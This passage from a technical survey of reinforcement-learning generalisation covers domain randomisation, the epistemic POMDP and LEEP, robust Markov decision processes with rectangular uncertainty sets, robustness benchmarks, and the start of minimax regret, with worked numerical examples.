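| Picking up and placing an object | Fixed ranges | 93.2% | 71.5% |
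| | ADR | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| | DexSim2Real | 96.8% | 92.3% |
| Rotating an object in the hand | Fixed ranges | 65.3% | 32.1% |
| | ADR | 63.8% | 42.5% |
| | DexSim2Real | 81.4% | 71.2% |

Fixed ranges and ADR again perform almost equally in simulation but differ clearly on the robot. The new method also adds other kinds of sensing, so better ranges do not explain all of its lead. It still loses ten percentage points when the task involves continuous contact, which is hard to simulate.

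### Policies that work out where they are

Akkaya and colleagues gave their policy a memory, internal values that it carries from one moment to the next. They suspected that a network of limited size could not memorise a separate solution for every environment in such a wide distribution, so it would have to learn to adjust during the episode.

Several experiments support this. In 10,000 simulated trials, the policy took about 5.6 seconds to flip the cube the first time and eventually about 4 seconds. When the researchers wiped its memory after the tenth flip, it slowed down sharply and then recovered. It did the same when they changed the physics in the middle of a trial. They also trained a small separate network to predict from the policy's memory whether the cube was larger or smaller than average, though they had not trained the policy to record the cube's size. The predictions were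 close to chance at the start of an episode, but more than 80% were correct after the policy had handled the cube for a while.

A policy that adapts like this can do better than any fixed way of acting, as long as a few poor actions while it learns don't do too much harm. Does maximising average return always produce this behaviour when it is needed?

### When a visible environment is partly hidden

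With a simulator, an agent can draw new levels indefinitely, but other training sets are small. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) showed that maximising average return over a small set can produce an agent that performs poorly on new levels, even if they come from the same distribution as the training levels and there is no distribution shift in the usual sense.

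Their example is a robotic zookeeper that has to find and feed the otters. It can use a hand-drawn map, which clearly shows where they are, or look through the windows of one enclosure after another, which succeeds 95% of the time in every zoo. In the training zoos it can learn to read every map perfectly, so using the map gets more reward and ordinary training settles on it. In a new zoo the robot has to read a map it has never seen, and it succeeds with some probability $q$. Looking through the windows is better there whenever $q<0.95$. If the robot reads 80% of new maps correctly, looking through the windows instead lowers its success rate by 5 percentage points in training and raises it by 15 in new zoos. With enough training zoos, $q$ would rise above 0.95 and the map would become the right choice. The best policy therefore depends on how much the robot has been able to learn, as well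 as on what zoos are like.

A robot that cannot read the map reliably is in much the same position as one that has no map, even though the map contains all the information it needs. Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent sees only part of the state. Their POMDP is "epistemic" because the partial observability comes from the agent's limited knowledge.

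The construction starts with a prior $P(M)$, which assigns each environment $M$ a probability of being the true one. Each $M$ describes the whole family of levels, including those the agent has never seen. Training provides evidence $D$ about some of the levels. Bayes' rule combines the prior with this evidence to give a posterior $P(M\mid D)$, which spreads its probability over the environments consistent with $D$. In the zoo example, these environments match on the training maps but differ in how some of the other maps should be read.

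Each episode of the epistemic POMDP begins by drawing one environment from the posterior. The agent then acts in it until the episode ends, and sees its own state but not which environment it is in. Proposition 5.1 of the paper states that if the true environment really was a draw from the prior, a policy's expected return at test time equals its return in this POMDP:

$$J_{\mathrm{PO}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M)}\left[J_M(\pi)\mid D\right].$$

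The proof is one line, because the POMDP describes exactly the situation of an agent that knows only $D$. The proposition is useful because it turns generalisation into a known type of problem. The policy that does best in the POMDP has the highest expected return in the unknown environment, and it often differs from the policy that ordinary training finds.

The policy that maximises average reward can even consist of actions that are wrong in every possible environment. Suppose two environments are equally likely. In one, button 1 gives a reward of 1 and button 2 gives -2, and in the other these rewards are swapped. Doing nothing gives 0 in both. Each button gives -0.5 on average, so an agent without memory should do nothing, even though pressing the correct button would be better in either environment. Looking through the windows is similar, since it would never be the best action if the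 map were perfectly readable.

### Guessing the same wrong label twenty times

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the problem with a task close to ordinary image classification. The agent sees a picture of an item of clothing and must choose its type from ten labels. A correct guess ends the episode with no penalty. A wrong guess carries a penalty of 1, and the agent guesses again at the same picture, up to 20 times.

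Ghosh and colleagues trained DQN on 10,000 pictures. On the training pictures, the best policy is to give the right label immediately, which requires no memory or second guess. When an agent with this policy mislabels a new picture, it gets the same picture again and repeats the wrong label until time runs out. They compared DQN with an agent that guesses at random after one failure and another that tries labels from the most to the least likely. All three had the same training performance, but DQN did worst on new pictures.

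Suppose that, given its training, an agent should assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three possible labels. If it always gives the first, it is wrong 40% of the time and incurs a penalty of 20 each time, so its average penalty is 8. If it eliminates labels in order, starting with the most probable, its penalty is 0 with probability 0.6, 1 with probability 0.3 and 2 with probability 0.1, for an average of 0.5.

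An agent without memory cannot eliminate labels, but it can randomise. Ghosh and colleagues prove that it should choose each label with a probability proportional to the square root of how likely the label is to be correct. In this example, the probabilities are 47%, 33% and 19%, and the average penalty is about 1.7. Picking labels in direct proportion to their likelihood would give an average penalty of about 2.

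This problem does not arise in ordinary supervised learning, where the agent makes only one guess and the most likely label is the best answer however uncertain the agent is. In a sequential task, the agent's uncertainty changes what it should do next.

Adding randomness everywhere, a common way to encourage exploration, is not a general solution, because an agent should act randomly only where it is uncertain. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a tree of left and right turns, with the goal at either the far left or the far right. An agent without memory should choose at random at the top and then keep turning the same way. With ten turns, this reaches the goal half the time. If the agent also takes a wrong turn 10% of the time at each of the nine later junctions, its success rate falls to 19%.

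The same reasoning now appears in work on language models. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) points out that under the usual reinforcement learning objective, a model that has memorised the answers to its training problems is optimal and has no incentive to reconsider a line of thought. *ECHO* (2026) constructs tasks and proves that a policy that uses evidence from earlier turns always succeeds on them, while one that ignores this evidence succeeds with probability at most $2^{1-d}$ over $d$ turns, or about 0.2% for ten turns.

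### LEEP

Solving the epistemic POMDP exactly would mean keeping track of every environment that fits the evidence, which is impractical when each one is a set of images and rules. Ghosh and colleagues therefore propose an approximation, Linked Ensembles for the Epistemic POMDP, or LEEP:

1. Draw several random samples, with repetition, from the training levels. Each sample stands for one environment that the evidence allows.
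2. Train a separate policy on each sample with PPO. The main experiments used four.
3. Penalise each policy for departing from a combined policy, so that they agree where they can.
4. At test time, act on the combined policy. It gives each action the highest probability that any of the separate policies gives it, and then scales these numbers to add up to 1.

In symbols, policy $\pi_i$ minimises

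$$L(\pi_i)=L_{\mathrm{PPO}}(\pi_i)+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid s)\right)\right],\qquad \bar\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\max_j \pi_j(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}\max_j \pi_j(a'\mid s)}.$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. If two policies both choose left with probability 0.9 and right with 0.1, so does the combined policy. If the second policy's probabilities are reversed, the highest probability either policy gives each action is 0.9, so the combined policy chooses between the actions at random. Disagreement between the policies serves as a sign of uncertainty, so the agent acts randomly roughly where it doesn't know what to do.

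Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four games from Procgen, a benchmark of 16 games with automatically generated levels. The agents trained on 200 levels and then played new ones. LEEP did better than PPO on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about as well on BigFish. When only 50 Maze levels were available, PPO's score on new mazes fell during training until it was below that of the untrained network. LEEP avoided this. *Learning Algorithms for Intelligent Agents and Mechanisms* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, reports that LEEP's score on Maze rose from 5.11 with the smallest ensemble to 6.91 with the largest.

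*Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) compares LEEP with PPO and with ExpGen, the method it introduces, on all 16 games. Each cell gives the score on the training levels, then the score on new levels.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 9.1 → 5.6 | 9.4 → 6.6 | 9.6 → 8.3 |
| Heist | 6.1 → 2.4 | 7.1 → 4.5 | 9.4 → 7.4 |
| BigFish | 8.9 → 2.9 | 8.9 → 4.9 | 7.0 → 6.0 |
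| Dodgeball | 6.4 → 2.2 | 3.3 → 1.9 | 5.8 → 2.9 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 → 8.6 | 6.7 → 7.3 | 9.8 → 8.8 |
| Miner | 11.3 → 7.8 | 1.9 → 1.1 | 9.0 → 8.0 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 → 24.9 | 5.3 → 3.2 | 34.3 → 31.0 |

LEEP beat PPO on new levels in only three of the 16 games, Maze, Heist and BigFish. In Miner and StarPilot it scored badly even on the training levels, so its problem there was learning the game. Part of the reason may be that LEEP divides the available experience among several policies. The results support the theory in the games where it applies most directly, those in which a player who is unsure of the way can benefit from exploring, but they don't show that LEEP is a good general-purpose algorithm.

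ExpGen replaces LEEP's random actions with deliberate exploration. It trains ten policies to earn reward and another to visit as many states as possible. When enough of the reward-seeking policies agree, the agent follows them, and otherwise it explores for a few steps and checks again. Zisselman and colleagues had observed that exploring is much harder to memorise than the route to a reward. On Maze, the exploration score was 1.7% lower on new levels than on training levels, compared with 38.8% for reward. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) similarly reports that, in imitation learning, human demonstrators who lacked some information about the task, and so had to explore, provided better training data for new mazes and for a real robot inserting pegs.

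An experiment by Zisselman and colleagues also shows the limits of giving an agent a memory. They hid the walls and the cheese, so the agent had to find its way by bumping into things. After training on 128 mazes, it solved 85% of them, but on new mazes it did about as well as a random policy. It had learned to recognise which of the 128 mazes it was in. Memory helps an agent adapt only if the training levels are too varied for it to recognise them.

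All these methods assume that an uncertain agent can try actions without serious consequences. A wrong turn in a maze wastes a little time, but a wrong step in lava world may end the episode. Zisselman and colleagues say that exploration should be restricted where a single wrong action could be disastrous, and leave this problem open.

In standard CoinRun, the coin is at the right-hand end of both training and new levels, so a small gap between an agent's scores on the two is no evidence that it is pursuing the coin.

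### What the designer has to supply

Domain randomisation requires someone to decide what to vary. ADR widens the ranges automatically, but people still list the parameters and set the performance thresholds. The resulting ranges reflect what the agent can handle, which may not match what it will meet. In other systems, people also set the final ranges. *ADEPT* (2026), another robot manipulation project, widens the ranges during training, but only up to preset limits, such as half to twice a joint's default stiffness. For a humanoid robot that plays tennis, engineers let the ball's bounciness vary between 0.71 and 0.79 and its air drag between 0.01 and 0.04, according to 虎嗅网. *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data* (2026), which introduced the robot, found that randomising the ball's behaviour and the robot's observations made precise measurement of the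 real system unnecessary, although the engineers still had to know that the ball was what mattered.

There is little theory to guide these choices, and engineers often rely on trial and error. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) reports that randomising the strength of the motors' response brought no clear benefit on real trails. The factors to vary are different for agents that use software tools. *AgentRobustBench* varies the wording of requests, temporary tool failures and the presence of irrelevant tools.

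These decisions amount to a prior over environments. *SPiDR* (2025) explicitly treats the randomisation distribution as a prior for the real system's unknown parameters. Proposition 5.1 holds only if the true environment is drawn from that prior. If it isn't, the best policy in the epistemic POMDP may do badly in reality, and this can't be detected from the calculation.

A prior can leave out something important. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot from 2018 for which randomising the dynamics was not enough. Engineers first had to correct the simulator's model of the motors and then randomise only what remained uncertain. More data from the same simulator would not have helped, because Bayes' rule never raises a probability that starts at zero. The CoinRun training levels had the same problem, because the coin never moved.

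A prior can also include every possibility and get the probabilities wrong. Ghosh and colleagues use a simple case to show how sensitive the best policy is to rare environments. An action pays 1 per step in a common environment and costs $c$ per step in a rare one, which occurs with probability $\epsilon$. Refusing to act pays zero. The action's average reward is

$$(1-\epsilon)-\epsilon c.$$

Let $c=150$. A designer who estimates the probability of the rare environment at 1 in 200 calculates that acting gains 0.245 per step on average, and concludes that the agent should act. If the true probability is 1 in 100, the agent loses 0.51 per step on average. An agent that chose its actions at random would lose only half as much, even though acting is best in 99% of environments. Telling 1 in 200 from 1 in 100 takes a great deal of data, which seldom exists for a rare disaster.

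Even a correct prior protects people only on average. When an agent maximises expected return, small gains in many levels can outweigh a large loss in a few. If the levels that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one are rare, the agent loses little expected return by pursuing the proxy. *SPiDR* similarly points out that a policy can keep its average number of safety violations across all the simulated levels within a limit and still exceed that limit on the real robot.

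A designer who is worried about leaving something out can widen the ranges, but this can also make the policy worse. *ZEST* (2026), a project on athletic robots, varies its simulator cautiously because too much variability can make policies overly conservative or aggressive. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Manipulation via a Unified Hand Action Space* (2026) compares two policies for turning a cube on a real robot hand. The policy trained on that hand alone averaged 2.0 successes before dropping the cube, and the policy trained on several kinds of hand averaged 1.1. Each policy had only ten trials, and the results varied widely, but the paper plausibly suggests that the broader policy did worse because it could use only movements that were safe for every hand.

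Theory also suggests that training over more environments can reduce real-world performance. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) cites a known bound on how much performance a policy can lose between simulation and reality when the designer treats $N$ candidate simulators as equally likely. The bound grows as $N^3\log N$, so doubling the number of candidates makes it more than eight times as large. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound.

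The alternative it studies is to fit the distribution to recordings from the real system, so that training concentrates on plausible physics. This replaces some guesswork with measurement, and is probably the better choice where recordings exist. But recordings describe the conditions in which they were made. A robot's recordings from dry floors give little information about how often it will encounter wet ones, so the designer has to get that probability from somewhere else or choose an objective that does not require it, such as worst-case return.

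## Optimising for the worst case

The designer in the earlier example had to know whether the disastrous environment occurs one time in 200 or one time in 100. A designer who considers only the worst outcome doesn't need this number. Acting loses 150 per step in the disastrous environment and refusing loses nothing in either environment, so by this standard the agent should refuse however rare the disaster is. The designer still has to specify which environments are possible.

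The uncertainty set, written $\mathcal{P}$, contains these possibilities. In the standard theory, each member $P$ is a complete set of transition probabilities, one way the environment might respond to every action in every state. A robust Markov decision process is the problem of finding the policy with the best guarantee over the whole set:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\;J(\pi,P).$$

$J(\pi,P)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ when the environment follows $P$. The minimum is the policy's lowest expected return across the environments in the set, and the maximum selects the policy for which this lowest return is highest. If the real environment belongs to the set, the agent's expected return will be at least that high, though the return in a single episode can still be lower.

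Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, describes the problem as a game in which the designer chooses a policy and then an imaginary adversary, sometimes called Nature, chooses the transition probabilities that make that policy perform worst. The idea goes back to 1973, but much of the present theory comes from Iyengar (2005) and from Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. They wanted to protect policies against errors in estimated probabilities, because a policy that is best for the estimates can do badly if they are slightly wrong. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) extended the theory to a wider class of uncertainty sets.

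This formulation directly covers only one of the five places where a shift can enter, the transition dynamics. It can also cover the starting state if the designer adds a first step in which the environment picks the level. In lava world, the adversary would then choose where to put the bridge. A tilted camera requires a different formulation, in which the adversary changes what the agent observes.

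### When memory improves the guarantee

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that depends only on the present state. Grand-Clément shows with a small example that this can fail once there is an uncertainty set. Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to a room with a reward of 1, the other to an empty room, and both rooms lead straight back to the corridor. The uncertainty set has two members, one with the reward behind door 1 and one with it behind door 2. The adversary picks one before the start and cannot change it later.

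The agent is in a room at every second step. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that always found the paying room would collect

$$0.9+0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots=\frac{0.9}{1-0.9^2}\approx 4.74.$$

A fixed policy chooses door 1 with the same probability $x$ on every visit to the corridor. Its return is $4.74x$ if door 1 is the right one and $4.74(1-x)$ if it is the wrong one. An agent that always takes door 1 is therefore guaranteed a return of only 0. The lower of the two returns is highest at $x=\tfrac12$, where the agent is equally likely to choose either door on each visit and is guaranteed a return of about 2.37.

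An agent with a memory can toss the coin once. If the first room pays, it keeps using the same door, and otherwise it switches to the other for good. It finds the paying room half the time on the first attempt and every time after that, so it guarantees

$$0.9\times\tfrac12+0.9^3+0.9^5+\dots\approx 4.29.$$

An agent with memory loses only 0.45, half the value of the first reward, because it doesn't know at first which environment it is in. Memory helps because the adversary can't change the environment once it has chosen one, and the first outcome reveals which one it chose. The policy for the Rubik's cube also relied on the environment staying fixed when it inferred the cube's size during an episode.

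The advantage disappears if the designer adds a third environment, in which each door leads to the paying room half the time. There is nothing to learn there, and every policy earns 2.37, so no policy can guarantee more. Adding this environment lowers the best guarantee from 4.29 to 2.37, even though it lies exactly halfway between the other two and looks milder than either.

### Why the worst case can be hard to compute

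In the corridor, trying a policy in both environments reveals its worst case. But an uncertainty set usually has infinitely many members, and finding the worst one for even a single policy can be NP-hard. A fast general method for doing so would also quickly solve a large class of other problems, and most experts doubt that such a method exists.

Grand-Clément adapts a proof by Joel Goh and coauthors. It starts from a known NP-hard problem, the Hamiltonian cycle. Given a map of towns joined by one-way roads, is there a round trip that visits every town exactly once? The proof turns the map into a robust decision process:

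1. Each town becomes a state. There is only one action, "travel on", so the policy has nothing to decide.
2. The traveller starts at home. Every visit home pays 1, and the other towns pay nothing.
3. The adversary sets the probability of taking each road. The probabilities of the roads out of a town add up to 1, as they must. The uncertainty set also requires the probabilities of the roads into each town to add up to 1.

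To make the return as low as possible, the adversary has to keep the traveller away from home. The condition on incoming roads limits how far it can go. It implies that in the long run the traveller spends equal time in all the towns it keeps visiting, so with $n$ towns it gets home at least once every $n$ steps on average. The lowest conceivable return comes from getting home exactly every $n$ steps:

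$$1+\gamma^{n}+\gamma^{2n}+\dots=\frac{1}{1-\gamma^{n}}.$$

Irregular visits with the same average spacing would give a higher return, because moving one visit earlier adds more discounted value than moving another later by the same amount removes. The adversary can reach the minimum only if the traveller always comes home after exactly $n$ steps, which requires a round trip through every town. With five towns and a discount factor of 0.9, the worst-case return is 2.44 if such a trip exists and higher if it doesn't. A fast way to compute worst-case returns would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether the map has such a trip.

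Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) prove in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* that finding even a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard when the uncertainty set is a finite list of environments. A popular method repeatedly finds the worst environment for the current policy and adjusts the policy slightly to do better there. Earlier papers, including one by Kitamura, had claimed that this method reliably finds a nearly optimal policy. The new paper refutes the claim with an example that has three states, two actions and two environments. One policy has a worst-case cost of 0.505 and another has 0.1, but every small change to the first policy makes it worse. If the method starts at the first policy and takes small steps, it remains stuck there.

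### Letting the adversary choose separately in each state

The towns are difficult because the condition on incoming roads ties the adversary's choices together. A high probability on the road from one town into another leaves less for every other road into the same place. The calculation becomes manageable if the designer removes such ties, which is what rectangularity means. The theory distinguishes two forms:

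- In an **sa-rectangular** set, the adversary chooses separately for every pair of a state and an action. Its choice for one pair never restricts its choice for another.
- In an **s-rectangular** set, the adversary chooses separately for every state, but its choices for different actions in the same state may depend on each other.

An uncertainty set is called rectangular when it contains every combination of the permitted choices, just as a rectangle contains every combination of its permitted horizontal and vertical coordinates.

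The standard way to solve an ordinary decision process is to compute a value $v(s)$ for each state, the best expected return from that state onwards. The calculation starts with a guess and improves it with the Bellman update, which sets the value of a state to the best action's reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. The robust version for an sa-rectangular set adds a minimum:

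$$v(s)\leftarrow\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')\,v(s')\Big].$$

$\mathcal{P}_{sa}$ contains the permitted probabilities for the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. For each action, the computer finds the permitted probabilities that give the lowest value, then picks the action whose lowest value is highest. It repeats this for every state until the values settle. Each pass multiplies the largest remaining error by at most the discount factor $\gamma$, so when $\gamma = 0.9$, 22 passes are enough to reduce the error tenfold. In an earlier conference paper, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2003), Nilim and El Ghaoui showed that for one natural way of bounding the uncertainty, the robust calculation has the same worst-case complexity as the ordinary one.

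For an s-rectangular set, the adversary chooses the probabilities for all actions in a state together, so the update has to consider the policy's whole mixture of actions there:

$$v(s)\leftarrow\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid s)}\;\min_{P_s\in\mathcal{P}_s}\;\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P_s(s'\mid a)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Here the best policy may have to randomise, as the coin-tossing agent does in the corridor. In the sa-rectangular case it never needs to.

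Both updates work because, once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process. Its "actions" in each state are the permitted probabilities, and it can choose the most harmful ones there regardless of its choices in other states. Memory also becomes unnecessary if the s-rectangular set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members. The set in the original corridor example is s-rectangular, but memory helped there because the set lacks these mixtures.

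Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024) show in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a weaker condition is not enough in general. For state-by-state calculation to give the right worst-case return for every possible reward function, the set has to be rectangular in one of these two senses. Some other sets work when the reward doesn't depend on the next state, but in those cases a rectangular set gives the same answers. Designers can still handle other sets with approximations or methods that exploit a particular structure.

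### The price of a free adversary

Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by giving the adversary more freedom, possibly more than the world has. In the corridor, the best guarantee depends heavily on what the adversary may do:

| When the adversary decides which room is behind each door | Best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Once, before the start | 4.29 |
| Before each choice, without knowing which door the agent will take | 2.37 |
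| After seeing which door the agent takes | 0 |

The last row corresponds to making the set sa-rectangular. The adversary can then choose what is behind each door independently, so it can put the empty room behind both, even though the designer's original list contained no such environment. Every policy now has a worst-case return of zero, and the objective cannot be used to choose between them.

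The same thing happens whenever one unknown quantity affects many states. For example, a drone might have to fly 1,000 metres to a site and back at an airspeed of 10 metres per second, in a steady wind of at most 5 metres per second along the route. In the strongest wind, the leg against the wind takes 200 seconds and the leg with it takes 67, so the trip takes at most 267 seconds. A rectangular set treats the wind on each leg as a separate choice, so it allows a headwind in both directions, which would make the trip take 400 seconds. A planner using this set would keep a drone with a 300-second battery on the ground, even though the drone could complete the trip in any steady wind within the limit.

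The usual complaint about rectangular sets is that they produce overly cautious policies. Whether the caution is excessive depends on the application. If the wind can turn during the flight, 400 seconds is a realistic worst case. Grand-Clément proves that with an sa-rectangular set, the best guarantee stays the same even if the adversary can change the probabilities at every step. The cautious policy therefore also protects against conditions that keep changing, which is valuable if they do. But if a robot's floor is equally slippery everywhere, the policy sacrifices performance to guard against a floor that becomes slippery wherever the robot is most vulnerable.

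### How the size of the set changes the policy

Designers often build an uncertainty set by estimating the transition probabilities and then including everything within some distance $\epsilon$ of the estimate. The choice of $\epsilon$ can determine what the agent does.

Suppose a robot can reach its goal by a short route, which passes ten cells beside lava, or by a detour, which passes only two. In each of these cells it may slip and fall in. Reaching the goal is worth 40 by the short route and 20 by the detour, a fall costs 60, and not moving at all is worth zero. If the probability of slipping in each cell is $p$, the expected returns without discounting are

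$$100(1-p)^{10}-60\quad\text{(short route)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 80(1-p)^{2}-60\quad\text{(detour)}.$$

The estimate of $p$ is 1%. The worst case is the highest value that the set allows, 1% plus $\epsilon$:

| $\epsilon$ (percentage points) | Short route, worst case | Detour, worst case | Best guarantee | Return if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.4 | 18.4 | Short route | 30.4 |
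| 1 | 21.7 | 16.8 | Short route | 30.4 |
| 2 | 13.7 | 15.3 | Detour | 18.4 |
| 5 | −6.1 | 10.7 | Detour | 18.4 |
| 10 | −28.8 | 3.4 | Detour | 18.4 |
| 15 | −42.5 | −3.6 | Not moving | 0 |

Small errors add up along a path, so raising $\epsilon$ from 1 to 2 percentage points is enough to make the robot switch to the detour. If the original estimate was right, the detour lowers the return by 12 on every trip. A set that is too small can leave the robot on the worse route. If the true probability of slipping is 5%, a designer who allowed for only one extra percentage point sends the robot along the short route with a guarantee of 21.7, but the robot averages about −0.1. It would have averaged 12.2 on the detour. At 15 percentage points, the safest policy is to do nothing, so the robot is useless.

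Data can help set the size of the uncertainty set. Wiesemann and colleagues use a record of past transitions to construct a set that contains the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, say 95%. The best policy for this set then achieves its guaranteed return with at least the same confidence. In the lava example, one slip in 100 recorded steps is compatible with a true rate as high as about 5.4%, by the usual 95% interval, so the robot should take the detour. With 100 slips in 10,000 steps, the upper limit is about 1.2%, so it should take the short route.

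As with domain randomisation fitted to recordings, data from a dry floor don't cover a wet one, and adding more dry-floor data can shrink the uncertainty set until it excludes wet floors. A set meant for distribution shift therefore has to be larger than the data suggest, and somebody has to choose how much larger.

### Approximations for large problems

The robust Bellman update visits every state, which is impossible for a robot with cameras and dozens of joints. Some algorithms for such problems train a second neural network to act as the adversary. In RARL, this network pushes the robot with forces of limited strength. The robot's policy learns to earn reward despite the pushes, while the adversary learns to make it fail, so training concentrates on the policy's current weaknesses. In ATLA, the adversary disturbs what the agent observes. Neither algorithm carries out the exact minimisation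 in the definition, because a trained adversary may miss the worst disturbance.

Some protection comes from a simpler change. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning adds a bonus for acting unpredictably to the ordinary objective:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\Big(r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big)\right].$$

The entropy $\mathcal{H}$ measures how random the policy's choice is in a given state, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. SAC, the algorithm used in the relay and traffic experiments described earlier, maximises this kind of objective. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that doing so in the training environment, with a suitably transformed reward, also raises a lower bound on the worst-case return over a set of similar environments. A larger $\alpha$ makes this set larger.

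A maximum-entropy agent's random actions serve as small disturbances, so it practises recovering from them and sees a wider range of states. It also tends to learn several ways of doing a task. Eysenbach (2021) describes a test in which a robot had to insert a peg into a hole and the researchers moved the hole to make it fail. When they moved it by up to 1 centimetre, ordinary and maximum-entropy policies both always succeeded. When they moved it by up to 2 centimetres, the ordinary policy almost never succeeded, while the maximum-entropy policy succeeded in 95% of trials.

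The word "some" in the title matters because the designer doesn't choose the uncertainty set here. The policy and the weight on entropy determine the set, which may not contain the shift the designer is worried about. Eysenbach recommends the method mainly for its simplicity and doesn't claim that it beats algorithms built for robustness.

### Results in benchmarks

To compare robust algorithms on equal terms, Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025) built *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark with more than sixty tasks and disturbances to observations, rewards, actions and the environment itself. They found significant deficiencies in both standard and robust algorithms.

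In *RobustRLlib* (October 2026), Chen, Hu and colleagues made a broader comparison. Their main experiment covers 14 robust and six standard algorithms under 220 different disturbances, in tasks such as locomotion, manipulation and driving. They trained each algorithm five times, either in undisturbed tasks or with its own robust procedure, then tested the policies without further learning. Scores are scaled so that 0 and 100 correspond to fixed reference returns for each task.

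The robust algorithms did better on average at all four levels of severity, though both groups' scores fell as the shifts grew. The robust algorithms' lead shrank from 10.3 points under the mildest shifts to 5.1 under the most severe, where people would most want the extra protection.

These averages don't isolate the effect of the worst-case objective, because Chen, Hu and colleagues count domain randomisation and several kinds of data augmentation as robust methods. Domain randomisation combined with SAC, which maximises an average rather than a worst case, scored best under changes in dynamics, the case for which the theory of robust decision processes was developed. The comparison with RARL is not quite fair, since RARL used different underlying algorithms, but it does not support the idea that training against an adversary is the best practical defence against changed dynamics.

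Policies sometimes coped well with shifts they were not trained for. A version of ATLA designed to withstand disturbed observations also did best under disturbed actions, and domain randomisation of the dynamics gave the best results when the robot's actions were delayed. Chen, Hu and colleagues conclude that the shift a method is designed for does not reliably predict which shifts it will handle well. A designer therefore has to test an algorithm on the shifts that matter rather than choose it from its description.

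Combined shifts were much harder. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the strongest algorithm that learns by interaction and the strongest that learns from recorded data under several changes at once. The tasks were Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, and Pusher, an arm that pushes an object. Both algorithms fell below half of their undisturbed scores. Changed dynamics lowered scores the most on both tasks. Delays were the next most harmful shift on Hopper, cutting the score by about two thirds because a late movement makes the robot fall over. On Pusher, moving the goal came next and cut the score by about a quarter.

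A policy can also score well while violating safety limits. When a robot arm had to open a drawer under shifted conditions, a policy trained with domain randomisation performed as well as SPiDR, a method that also limits safety violations. But SPiDR stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, while the policy trained with domain randomisation never did.

One experiment points to a problem with uncertainty sets based on distance. A policy that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements had to insert a battery into a computer mouse. Blurring changed the images by only 13% but cut performance to a third of its normal level. Changing the brightness altered the same images about seven times as much and had almost no effect. A set of every image within a fixed distance of the original could easily leave out the harmful change and consist mostly of harmless ones.

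### When one environment decides everything

Even with a well-chosen set, the worst-case objective depends only on a policy's return in the environment where it does worst. Grand-Clément gives an example with two environments. No policy can earn more than 1 in the first. Some policies earn 1 there and anything from 1 to 2 in the second, and the objective ranks them equally because they all have a worst-case return of 1. Another policy earns 0.5 in the first and 4 in the second, and the objective ranks it below all the others.

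The problem is most severe when the set contains an environment where the agent's actions don't affect its return, such as a maze with no path to the cheese. If the agent is rewarded only for reaching the cheese, every policy has a worst-case return of zero, so an agent that solves all the other mazes scores no better than one that stands still. The designer can remove impossible mazes from the set if there is a way to recognise them. Otherwise, the objective has to distinguish low returns caused by an impossible maze from those caused by poor play. Regret does this by comparing the agent's return with the best possible return in the same maze.

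## Minimising regret across environments

A robot has to cross ground that is either firm or icy, and it cannot tell which before it sets off. It must commit to taking a shortcut, taking a detour or waiting, and it cannot randomise between them. Its regret is the gap between the return it gets and the best return available on the same ground. The best return is 10 on firm ground (from the shortcut) and 5 on ice (from waiting).

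| Plan | Return, firm | Return, icy | Average return if firm is 95% likely | Lowest return | Regret, firm | Regret, icy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | **9.5** | 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Detour | 8 | 4 | 7.8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | **2** |
| Waiting | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The shortcut averages 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5 and the detour 0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 4 = 7.8, so a designer who maximises average return chooses the shortcut. A designer who cares only about the worst case chooses waiting, which always returns at least 5. A designer who minimises the largest regret chooses the detour, which is never more than 2 short of the best plan for the environment, while the shortcut and waiting can each fall 5 short.

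If the ground is firm 95% of the time, the detour gives up 1.7 per trip on average. Averaging would also favour the detour if the chance of firm ground were between 25% and 67%, but the regret rule doesn't require an estimate of that chance.

Write $J_\theta(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$. Regret and the minimax regret objective are then

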